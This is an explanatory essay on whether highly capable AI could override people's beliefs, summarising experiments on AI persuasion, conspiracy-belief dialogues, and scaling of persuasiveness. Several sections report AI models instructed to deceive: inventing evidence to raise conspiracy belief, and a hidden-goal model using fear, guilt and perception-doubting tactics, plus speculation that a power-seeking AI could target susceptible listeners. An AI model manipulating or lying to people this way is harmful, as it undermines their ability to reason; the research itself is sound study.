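# Could a vastly more capable system talk a person out of their beliefs? The limits of persuasion and how to reason about them

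## What would it mean for a system to override a person's beliefs?

Persuasion means changing what someone else believes. People persuade each other in elections, courtrooms, advertising and friendships, and chatbots (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to hold a conversation) now persuade people too. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) defines AI persuasion as a system changing what its users believe, and deliberately leaves intent out of the definition. One of its examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who in 2022 came to believe that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, although Google had never meant LaMDA to convince him of that.

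Some people who think about the risks of AI worry that a system far more capable than any human could talk people out of beliefs they firmly hold and put other beliefs in their place. This ability is usually called superpersuasion, meaning persuasive power well beyond that of the best humans. Writers differ on how far beyond, and much of the disagreement over whether superpersuasion is possible comes from people answering different questions.

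### Three claims under one word

The mildest claim is that a system can move the average listener further than a human expert can. This is a comparison of averages, and researchers can test it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and humans argue for policy positions in text chats with strangers. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who competed for a top prize of £1,000. The AI systems moved listeners further. Some writers already call this superpersuasion. Clark (2026), for example, used the word in the title above a summary of the experiments in *Import AI 462*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research.

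A much bolder claim is that a system could persuade most people of most things. The test is then how often listeners end up believing what the persuader wanted, not how the system compares with human experts. A system could beat every living debater and still fail with most listeners on most questions. Many believers in superpersuasion seem to mean something like this bolder claim. They reason that nearly everyone is susceptible to some gifted human persuader, so a system that combined all those persuaders' gifts should succeed with nearly everyone.

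Another claim is that a system could persuade anyone of anything. This is the closest to what "override" means, because the listener's prior beliefs, and the reasons for them, would make no difference to the outcome. It is also the easiest claim to refute, since one listener whom the system could not persuade would disprove it. Sceptics therefore tend to attack this claim, and believers reply that they never held it. The experiments with debaters provide little evidence either way, because a lead of a few points over a champion on questions of public policy is weak evidence that a system could make a devout person an atheist.

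### What a claim has to fix

The economist Bryan Caplan offered a good starting point for a sceptic in a 2023 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The host, Rob Wiblin, had just granted that even a superintelligent machine could manipulate people only so far, but said nobody knows where the limits lie. Caplan answered that no intelligence in the universe could put together ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way," he said, and Wiblin agreed.

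It is hard to disagree with them, but Caplan has set every condition against the persuader. The message is ten words long. The persuader has to convince one particular man and cannot look for an easier listener. The message also has to make him act against one of the strongest interests a person has.

A pseudonymous contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, trevor1, claims that some combination of roughly 50 to 200 words would convince more than 30% of people that the welfare of wild animals is really important, and that a superintelligence could find it. This text can be up to twenty times as long as Caplan's, and it can leave about 70% of people unconvinced. Most people have never had occasion to defend a view on the subject, and accepting this one requires nothing of them right away. Nobody has produced the text, so the claim is a conjecture, but trevor1 and Caplan could both be right.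 trevor1 also wants the same 200 words to make readers see that the society they grew up in is confused and deranged, which is much harder. Most people hold only a loose opinion about wild animal welfare, but their trust in their own society is closer to a conviction, meaning a belief that a person holds firmly and that supports, or draws support from, many other beliefs or the person's sense of who they are.

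The channel matters at least as much as the belief, and Caplan's own views support this. In the same interview he says that a psychologically normal person can hardly follow a biased news source for years without absorbing its outlook, even knowing about the bias, because discounting every item takes too much effort. He also estimates, from polls of his Twitter followers, that his book *Selfish Reasons to Have More Kids* persuaded some hundreds of people to have children, though self-reports to an author one follows are not strong evidence. Wiblin, whose wife was pregnant at the time, put the chance that the book had tipped him at 10% or 20%, and said the decision had been close anyway. Caplan therefore accepts that long exposure or a whole book can change people, at least among readers already close to that decision in the book's case. His doubts are about short messages, since he denies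 that ten words could end his life, and about arguments addressed to settled adults. He told Gus, the host of the Utilitarian Podcast, that people over thirty are very hard to persuade of anything important.

Anyone who claims that a system could override a person's beliefs also has to specify what the system knows about that person. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the persuader and listener were strangers who typed to each other for a median of fourteen minutes. A system that had talked with someone every day for months would start out knowing more about them. One commenter on *My brush with superhuman persuasion*, a LessWrong forum post, expects AI to discover each person's deepest secrets, fears and desires and then work out what would make that person give in.

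People can also "fold" under blackmail, so the word leaves open whether threats, bribes, drugs and lies count as persuasion. On the forums where the term "superpersuasion" circulates, at least one sceptic took it to mean plain talk and dismissed it as senseless for a year and a half, until a friend explained that it was supposed to include blackmail, bribery, deception and drugs. Older research also defined persuasion broadly. Burtell and Woodside summarise the work of the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues, who named four factors in successful persuasion: the communicator, the content, the audience and how long the response lasts. Under "communicator", Hovland's group included the ability to offer incentives such as money.

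Counting bribes and threats makes superpersuasion much easier to believe in and much less surprising, because people with money or guns have always been able to make others comply. The harder question is whether words alone could override a person's beliefs. Lies are hard to classify here because they consist only of words but fall outside rational persuasion, which gives the listener reasons and evidence to assess. Most people would call them manipulation, which is roughly influence that is neither force nor rational persuasion, though philosophers dispute the exact definition.

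Finally, *Slightly super persuasion will do*, another LessWrong post, argues that a system seeking power would not need to persuade everybody, because it could choose its listeners. It could look for the people who are easiest to sway, or concentrate on a few who matter, such as the head of an AI company, and drop those who resist. Suppose a message works on one listener in a thousand. It would almost certainly fail on Caplan, but it would win a thousand followers if sent to a million people. Readers of the post added that persuasion can involve more than words. Charles Manson held his followers with drugs and power games, and AI systems can already produce voices and images.

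### A ladder of levels

One forum post tries to put the possibilities in order, as a ladder that runs from feeble to absolute:

- Subhuman. The system can bring people round to a well-supported idea that it is explaining, but in general it does worse than a reasonably good salesman. The author thinks AI has already got this far.
- Ordinary human. It persuades about as well as a friend or relative who badly wants something, or the star of the local car dealership.
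- Charismatic leader. It matches the most persuasive people in history (the post names Steve Jobs, Hitler and Rasputin) and can give listeners aims they would never have chosen, such as devoting their lives to a cause.
- Hypnotic, which comes in two versions. In the mass version, the system works at the strength of a charismatic leader on a great many people at once, with an approach fitted to each and a common goal for all. In the "truly hypnotic" version, it gets people to do some things wildly out of character, by means that look spooky from outside.
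- Arbitrary control of behaviour. The system plays a noise and the listener's arm shifts an inch to one side. It plays another and the listener starts swinging an axe.

The author stops at the mass version of the hypnotic level and would be surprised if anything higher were possible. The author would be very surprised if arbitrary control were possible, but invites argument about the levels below it. This view reflects an idea about the ceiling, meaning the most that any persuader, however capable, could change a listener's beliefs through a given channel. The idea is that intelligence cannot always make up for a narrow channel, much as a superb chess program would lose to a mediocre player if it started with half its pieces.

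The ladder in the post, which took its author a day to write, is inconsistent. Most of its levels measure how deeply a system can affect one listener, but the mass version of the hypnotic level measures how many listeners it can affect at once. For any single listener, the author's stopping point is therefore hardly above the charismatic leader, a level that some humans have reached with some audiences. A person could accept that estimate and still fear a system that influenced each of ten million people as strongly as Rasputin influenced the Russian court.

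The debating experiments do not fit neatly on any one rung. In short chats, the AI shifted people's views on policy more than experts did, which ranks it above the car salesman at that one task, but it did not give any participant a new cause to live for.

### Beliefs, attitudes and actions

To "persuade" someone can mean several things. Burtell and Woodside report that Hovland and his colleagues distinguished opinions, which are a person's usual answers to specific questions, from attitudes, which are inclinations to approach or avoid someone or something. The two influence each other, but Burtell and Woodside think the most dangerous effects of persuasion come through attitudes, because attitudes are more closely connected to what people do.

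Actions can change independently of both. As the contributor who expects people to give in points out, a persuader who only wants something done need not convince anyone that it is good. People also often agree that a charity does excellent work and give it nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, and in which information-dense conversations, which shift attitudes best, were less effective at producing political action. They therefore tested an action directly, letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a chat with an AI system or a professional fundraiser. Those who had talked with the AI gave nearly 15 pence more on average. The money was real, but giving up part of a £1 bonus one has just received is a very small sacrifice.

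To measure views on policy, the same researchers had each listener rate agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group chatted with an AI about something harmless and unpolitical instead, because ratings can drift for reasons unrelated to the arguments. The percentage-point shift is the persuaded group's average agreement afterward minus the control group's, adjusted for initial ratings. If the persuaded group ended at 62 and a comparable control group at 50, the shift would be 12 points. In the first experiment, the elite debaters shifted listeners by 8.3 points, and the AI systems by 4.6 points more.

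Researchers call this a change of attitude, although in Hovland's vocabulary an answer to a specific question is an opinion. An average shift of 12 points could also mean that everybody moved by 12, or that 12 people in a hundred went from total rejection to total agreement while the rest stayed put. Only the second would resemble anything on the upper rungs of the ladder. Counting converts helps a little. Of the listeners who began as opponents, 48% ended as supporters after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the various groups of humans. But if the midpoint of the scale separates opponents from supporters, a move from 45 to 55 counts as a conversion just as a move from 5 to 95 does. Listeners also gave their second rating right after the chat. When the researchers asked again five to ten months later, about a seventh of the AI's effect remained.

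### Credence and Bayes' rule

Agreement with a policy mixes beliefs about facts with preferences. To describe beliefs alone, philosophers and statisticians use credence, which is how probable a person considers a claim to be, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A conviction usually involves a credence near 0 or 1, but a high credence is not enough to make a belief a conviction. Someone may be 0.99 sure that a shop opens at nine and give up the belief without distress when they find the door locked.

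Bayes' rule states how credence should change when evidence comes in. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the credence divided by one minus the credence:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

"Prior" means before the evidence and "posterior" means after it. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Say a listener has a credence of 0.2 that the town's water contains too much lead, which is prior odds of 1 to 4. A persuader produces a laboratory report that finds lead. Suppose the probability of such a report is 0.8 if the water is bad and 0.2 if it is fine, perhaps because the laboratory is careless. The likelihood ratio is then 4, so the posterior odds are 1 to 1 and the listener's credence should rise to 0.5. A neighbour who starts at 0.01 has prior odds of 1 to 99, and the same report raises them to 4 to 99,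 a credence of just under 0.04. Both have reasoned correctly, but the listener has moved by 30 percentage points and the neighbour by about 3. The persuader would need four independent reports of this quality to bring the neighbour past 0.5.

This gives "override" a more exact meaning for a single belief. If the neighbour reads one such report and becomes 90% sure that the water is bad, the evidence cannot account for the change, and something else about the persuader must have caused it. But this test can miss manipulation, because the likelihood ratio is the listener's own estimate, which a persuader can also distort. If the persuader forged the report and the neighbour believes it came from the best laboratory in the country, the neighbour can go from 1% to 90% sure while applying Bayes' rule correctly.

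## How far do current AI systems move beliefs in one conversation?

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that compared AI systems with debating champions as persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four between October 2025 and May 2026. The 6,923 listeners had 18,978 conversations in total, because many returned to discuss another issue. In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten positions on UK policy. In the fourth, it asked listeners to donate to a charity. Nobody told listeners whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The AI persuaders were commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. In the policy experiments, the researchers told them to persuade by giving information, because earlier work had found that strategy the most effective.

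### The human competition

The researchers sought skilled persuaders as well as ordinary people to compete against the AI. They recruited 132 ordinary people from an online survey panel, and another 87 who had won a four-round persuasion tournament. The 56 elite debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance and held about five practice conversations each with real listeners. In the second experiment, 43 debaters also had a coaching tool. They could use it to practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The third experiment added 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. They earned £140 an hour, learned the issues a week in advance and competed for additional cash prizes.

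The AI systems beat all of them. The AI shifted listeners by an average of 13.9 points relative to the control group across the first two experiments. Elite debaters shifted listeners by 8.3 points, or 9.7 after coaching. The canvassers shifted them by 6.9, about six points less than the AI in the same experiment.

The AI was better at fundraising than the canvassers, even though their firm had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift out of a £1 bonus by about 7 pence. The AI, which was instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves, increased it by about 21 pence.

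Individual talent made little difference among the human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that persuaders of the same class typically differed from one another by less than a point, and they could detect no differences among the elite debaters. No individual human outdid the AI's average. This weakens the argument that a system could achieve superpersuasion by combining the talents of the best human persuaders, since those talents do not seem to add much in a typed chat with a stranger. However, charisma may need a face, a voice or a longer acquaintance, in which case it would have had little effect in these experiments.

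### Why the AI did better

Much of the AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write and how fast. In the second experiment the researchers held some of the AI persuaders to roughly the length and speed of the debaters' messages. Hackenburg and colleagues' figures for the four kinds of persuader are:

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before reply | Shift against control |
|---|---|---|---|
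| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 8.3 points |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 9.7 points |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 seconds | just under 10 points |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | 13.9 points |

The restriction reduced the AI's persuasive effect by about four points, which put it level with the coached debaters. Because the restriction changed several things at once, the researchers looked for the change that explained the drop. They suggest it was lower claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. An automated process extracted the claims from each message and checked them against the web. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation, and the restricted AI made about 12.

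Across thirteen groups of persuaders, some human and some AI, the number of claims they made (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in how far the groups shifted their listeners. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between AI and human persuaders. Listeners' ratings are consistent with this. When the AI had to slow down, their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each, while their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the chat fell by about half as much.

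On a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the number of claims adds about the same amount of persuasion. Going from 12 claims to 37 increased the AI's effect by about four points, or roughly two and a half points per doubling. If that rate continued, which nobody has checked, another ten points would take more than 500 claims in one conversation, so adding claims would be a very inefficient way to override someone's beliefs.

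The evidence that claim density increases persuasion is good but indirect, because nobody randomly assigned how many claims each persuader made. Hackenburg and colleagues also cannot tell why more claims would persuade more. Each claim may persuade a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a listener finds convincing. Listeners may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

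The claims do not have to be true to shift beliefs. Accurate claims alone accounted for 75% of the variation in the shifts, compared with 89% for all claims together. Listeners were very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether listeners thought their partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect relation). Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. A false claim can mislead even a listener who updates correctly, as the forged laboratory report described earlier does.

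### What remained months later

In September 2026 the researchers asked the listeners from the policy experiments to rate the same positions again, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 of them did. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points right after the chat to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Listeners from the fundraising experiment received another £1 to keep or give away, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave this time.

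If a system has overridden someone's belief, the change should at least last after the conversation ends. By that standard, one chat with these systems overrides very little. The remaining 1.9 points could still come from a few listeners who changed sides permanently, but most of the apparent persuasion on the day was temporary, whether the persuader was an AI or a human. The researchers had not publicly registered the follow-up in advance, although they reused the statistical models they had registered for the main results.

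The 13.9-point result depends on the study's design, so it isn't a general measure of how far AI can change beliefs. Some features probably inflate it. The listeners were volunteers paid about £12 an hour, and people unwilling to read a stranger's arguments about public policy were unlikely to sign up. Many people also hold only loose opinions on such questions. Other features made persuasion harder, since the AI had only one short text chat to win over a stranger. The human persuaders included no politicians, negotiators or experienced salespeople, and nobody the listener already trusted.

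### Beliefs that are supposed to resist evidence

Conspiracy theories are a harder test of persuasion than public policy. Many psychologists have argued that people believe them to satisfy a need for control or certainty, or to keep their standing in a group. If they are right, counterevidence should have very little effect.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), participants named a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why they believed it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo received the explanation and argued against the theory for three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average. Belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell by 16.8 points more than in a control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, 27% of the believers who talked with the model ended below the midpoint of the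 scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Belief had not significantly recovered when the researchers followed up after ten days and after two months.

Those are the originally published figures. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted a correction in the study's public data archive, *Data from* (2024). It lowers the number of believers in the main analyses from the original abstract's 2,190 to 2,044, and still reports a drop in belief of about 20% that lasted two months.

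This change lasted, which is surprising given that changes in policy opinions faded. Part of the difference may come from the length of the follow-up, which was two months in one case and five to ten in the other. The arguments people hear afterwards may also matter. Someone who has changed their mind about a policy will keep hearing decent arguments for the other side, whereas someone who has learned why a favourite piece of evidence for a faked moon landing is worthless may never come across a better one. That is a guess, and no experiment has directly compared the two kinds of belief.

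In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), the same researchers, tested which features of the dialogue matter. They recruited 2,193 new participants, whose average belief in their conspiracy theories was about 81 out of 100. The standard dialogue lowered belief by 10.9 points in one experiment and by 14.6 in the other, while belief in the second experiment's control group changed by 1.4. The researchers also varied one feature at a time, by warning participants that the AI would try to change their minds, presenting the exchange as a debate, or telling the AI to inform and not to persuade. None of these changes detectably weakened the effect. Replacing the dialogue with a single message written for each participant preserved an estimated 79% of the effect.

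The only change that made a large difference was telling the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, which reduced belief by just 3.8 points. The AI instead told more stories and asked listeners to think about the harm their beliefs do to other people. These techniques, which one might expect a master manipulator to favour, did much worse than ordinary rebuttal. Similarly, in the debating experiments, human persuaders who said they had relied on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening did no better than those who had relied on facts.

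One result in *Just the Facts* is weak evidence against the claim-density account. Asking the AI to be brief halved the length of its messages and cut the number of claims per conversation from 26 to 18, yet the brief AI's estimated effect was 2.7 points larger. The evidence is weak because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, and at the rate found in the policy debates, losing a third of the claims should reduce the effect by only about a point and a half. When a person has named the three reasons for their belief, answering each one well may persuade them more than thirty further facts.

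Deference to AI explains little of the effect. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments and found that people who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but people with low trust still moved by almost 11 points. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, report that the method works even when people think the AI is a human. But when ChatGPT defended the consensus view of academic economists against popular misconceptions in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, it persuaded people less if they saw it as politically biased.

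Some of these beliefs are probably convictions. Among 320 people in *Just the Facts* who called their theory very or extremely important to their understanding of the world, the dialogues that used evidence lowered belief by an average of 8 points. In the 2024 experiments, the average drop at the highest level of importance was just under 6 points. So people did shift on beliefs that mattered to them, but most did not shift far. Even with the standard dialogue, only 16.5% and 23.1% of those who began above the midpoint ended below it.

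In the second 2026 experiment, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9. If a single person's credence fell from 0.805 to 0.659, their odds in favour of the theory would fall from about 4 to 1 to about 2 to 1. By Bayes' rule, evidence with a likelihood ratio of roughly 2 against the theory is enough to justify that change. Such evidence is modest, weaker than one report from a careless laboratory with a likelihood ratio of 4. A few good rebuttals of a well-studied theory should be much stronger evidence. On this reading, the typical believer lowered their belief too little, so it is hard to say that the conversation overrode their mind.

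If an AI persuades mainly through facts, it should struggle when hardly any are available. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran the dialogues within days of two attacks in the United States: the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The dialogues reduced belief in conspiracy theories about each attack by about 7 points relative to a control group. These drops were smaller than those for older theories, as one would expect, but still substantial. After the Trump shooting, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman, the model used less factual argument and more often asked questions and urged people not to conclude much yet.

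The dialogues also lowered belief by about 6 points more than a static list of the known facts did. The advantage may come from answering the listener's own reasons, since for older theories a single tailored message works almost as well as a dialogue.

It is unclear whether the change carries over to later events. Police caught a second gunman two months after the first assassination attempt on Trump, and people who had talked with the AI were less inclined to think the truth about this gunman would stay hidden. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no effect on beliefs about a church shooting in Michigan, although people who had talked with the AI believed somewhat less in conspiracies generally.

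### Arguing for the conspiracy

In all of these dialogues, the AI argued for the better-supported side. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether it needed that advantage to persuade people. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they felt uncertain about, and told a model to argue either for or against it. In most of the experiments, the model was allowed to lie.

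A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size between the two effects was well within chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o performed about as well in both directions. Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

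One listener began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, and by the end of the conversation the listener was 99% confident and writing about the need to stand up to people in power. The researchers then held a second conversation with everyone the AI had misled, going through the false claims, and this listener's confidence dropped to 10%. A belief that falls that far in one further conversation was never tied to much else in the person's mind, so the 99% figure alone would make it seem that the AI had implanted a firmer conviction than it had.

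The averages show the same reversal in a milder form. In the first experiment, correction lowered belief by 19.2 points and left people almost 6 points below where they had started. False beliefs planted by an AI are therefore easy to remove if someone corrects them immediately. Nobody knows how long they would last without correction, because it would be unethical to leave thousands of people misinformed for ten months.

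There were also signs that truth has some advantage, at least for large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of listeners moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. The share of listeners who said they would post something in favour of their theory on social media fell by 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it, but rose by at most 9 points after they heard the case for it, and the rise was not statistically clear for any model. People seem to be more careful with a claim when their reputation depends on it than when they are rating it for a researcher.

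In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims. The amount it raised belief fell to under 5 points, while the amount it lowered belief stayed at about 11. The first number fell partly because the model sometimes started with accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. The remaining effect is harder to guard against, because a persuader can pick true facts that sound suspicious and leave out the context that explains them. Checking each claim separately will find nothing wrong.

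These experiments used undecided people because believers and sceptics differ in too many other ways to compare fairly. They show that an AI can move an undecided person about equally in either direction. They did not test whether it could turn a committed sceptic into a believer, which is closer to what people fear.

### Telling a system to manipulate

Invented evidence is manipulative, but it still looks like argument. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) also covers other tactics. It defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. The researchers work at Google DeepMind and tested its model Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

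Each person gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement, then learned more about it and gave their opinion again. A third of them talked with a model that had a hidden goal and explicit orders to manipulate. Another third talked with a model that had the hidden goal but no such orders, and was told not to deceive. The rest read one-sided arguments on cards. Afterwards the researchers offered everyone ways to act on their opinion, such as signing a petition, or spending part of their bonus on a donation, an investment or a trial of the supplement. The petition, the funds and the supplements did not exist, but people believed their choices were real.

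In finance, both versions of the model changed people's minds more often than the cards did, and got more of them to commit money to their choice. On policy, the model also did better than the cards at changing beliefs and getting signatures, but not clearly better at getting donations. Its results in health were poor, and the version not told to manipulate people was worse than the cards at strengthening opinions that people already leaned towards. The health cards were written as reviews by other users, which people may have found unusually convincing. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on almost every measure, so findings from those two countries may not hold elsewhere.

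Orders to manipulate people changed how the model talked. Another AI model checked the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses from the model with explicit orders and in 8.8% of responses from the model without them. But the two versions were about equally persuasive on policy. The orders clearly helped in only a few cases, such as getting people to switch from one supplement to the other.

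Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less belief change, while disparaging other groups and casting doubt on the listener's surroundings were correlated with more. This is weak evidence that fear backfires. Akbulut and colleagues did not correct for the number of correlations they examined, and causation could easily run the other way if the model used fear and guilt mainly when a listener was already resisting.

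## Does a more capable system persuade more?

All of these results come from particular models, so they are a guide to a vastly more capable system only if we know how persuasion changes as models improve. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025 by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, is the largest study of that question. In it, 19 models argued for 707 political positions in text chats with British adults. Kobi Hackenburg also led the later experiments with debaters, which measured persuasion in the same way.

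The levers experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people. Participants could stop after two exchanges and earn the same fee, but conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes, so most people stayed by choice. A 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved participants by about 3 points more. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

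The "levers" are things a developer or a campaigner could change to make a system more persuasive. The researchers varied the size of the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the listener.

### Larger models

A common measure of a model's size is the amount of computing used in its initial training on a vast body of text. The researchers estimate that training the largest model in the levers study took over 60,000 times more computing than training the smallest. Across all the models, each tenfold increase in computing was associated with 1.59 more points of persuasion (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13).

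The effect of a model's size is hard to separate from the effect of post-training, the further training that turns it into a usable chatbot, because commercial developers keep their methods secret. The researchers therefore gave identical post-training to a set of open models, which anyone can download and train further. Among these, the gain was 1.83 points per tenfold increase. Among the models that developers had post-trained themselves, it was 0.32, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, so there may be no relation. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), although those two took an estimated five and twelve times more computing.

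Even on the steeper slope, each point costs more than the last. A developer that raises its spending from $10 million to $100 million gains a point or two, and it has to spend $1 billion to gain the same again.

People who only read a message show a similar pattern. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, showed 25,982 Americans short political messages, some written by human researchers and 720 by 24 models. They measured a model's size by its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A tenfold increase in parameters added about 2.9 points. This looks steeper than the result for conversations, but the two results use different measures of size and can't be compared directly. Much of the gain also seems to come from small models failing to write coherently and stay on topic. Models that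 often failed at either persuaded nobody. After adjusting for these failures, the researchers could no longer detect an effect of size. The best models already had perfect scores on both.

A curve that flattens out fitted those data best. It predicted that a model 100 times larger than the biggest one tested would gain only 1.25 points, though the researchers had to assume the size of that biggest model. An earlier version of the work, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), put the ceiling for single messages at about 12 points and added that models trained to persuade might exceed it. For conversations, a curve that could bend predicted the results no better than a straight line, on which each tenfold increase brings the same gain. Perhaps a better model has more chances to use its abilities in a conversation, because it has to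 answer whatever the listener brings up.

### Models released since

Neither study tested the models of late 2025. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and argue that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. In their first experiment, conversations with four models raised the share of people who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video of under a minute. When the models argued against a higher minimum wage, support for their side rose by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement from an earlier study. That earlier study used the older Claude 3.5 and found no clear difference between AI and human persuasion.

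This change is real, but it doesn't isolate the effect of capability, because a conversation and a short video differ in much more than the intelligence behind them. Capability also doesn't explain the ranking of the models well. The Claude models were the most persuasive, and Grok 4 was the least persuasive overall, although its developer, xAI, had reported that it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of expert knowledge. Differences in post-training could explain the ranking at least as well as differences in general ability.

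The AI systems in the debating experiments were newer still. They averaged 13.9 points, 3.3 more than the 10.6 that Hackenburg and colleagues give as typical of leading models in the levers study. At the rate found in the levers study, a gain of that size would take about 120 times more computing. But the two studies used different issues, instructions and lengths of conversation, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from better models.

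Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran fifteen models, from the small Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, through nine automated tests in which software instead of a person plays the listener or judges the arguments. Models with greater general capability ranked higher on most tests of rational persuasion, but not on two of the three tests of manipulation. The more capable models often refused the manipulative tasks, and a refusal counted as zero, so a low score there may reflect unwillingness more than inability.

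### Training, instructions and personal information

In the levers study, other changes often mattered more than size:

| What changed | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Selecting replies with a reward model, open models | 2.3 |
| Selecting replies with a reward model, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Training on persuasive conversations, open models | 0.3 (within chance) |
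| Instructions to give facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size and differ only in OpenAI's post-training. On the levers slope, it would take about 160 times more computing to produce the 3.5-point gap between them. OpenAI has not explained what it changed, and nothing suggests that it was trying to make the model more persuasive.

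The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. They first trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations they had collected, but this had no detectable benefit. Their second method used a reward model, which is a program that scores a model's outputs. They built it by training a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations between GPT-4o and people whose change of opinion they had measured. The copy learned to predict, from a conversation up to a given point, how persuaded the listener would end up. In new conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the listener saw only the one that the reward model scored highest.

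This did not train the persuading model. The model only had to produce one good reply in twelve, because the reward model chose which one to use. Even so, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report in the study's preprint that the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, rose from about 6 points to about 9. That matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which took an estimated fifty times more computing to train. According to the published abstract, post-training increased persuasion by up to 51%.

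The right instructions increased persuasion by up to 27%. A model told to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points on average, and one told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Telling the model to draw out the listener's views before arguing, or to appeal to the listener's moral values, worked less well than the plain instruction. Focusing on facts may not always help, though. Chen and colleagues reused the fact-focused instructions and found no overall benefit. With these instructions, GPT-4.1's effect fell from 17.1 points to 12.7, while the differences for the other three models in that experiment were small enough to be due to chance.

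Personal information made models only slightly more persuasive, which was surprising. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the listener's initial rating and reasons, and in some experiments also age, gender, party and other details. No version added more than a point. Smaller studies found similar results. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) detected no difference in persuasiveness between GPT-4's tailored and generic messages. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found no clear benefit from either tailoring or interaction.

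These results count against the idea that a system could study a person's profile and find a hidden argument that would persuade them. They are weaker evidence about a system that knows someone well, because a party affiliation and a paragraph of reasons reveal little about a person, and a model without this information can still learn the listener's reasons by talking to them.
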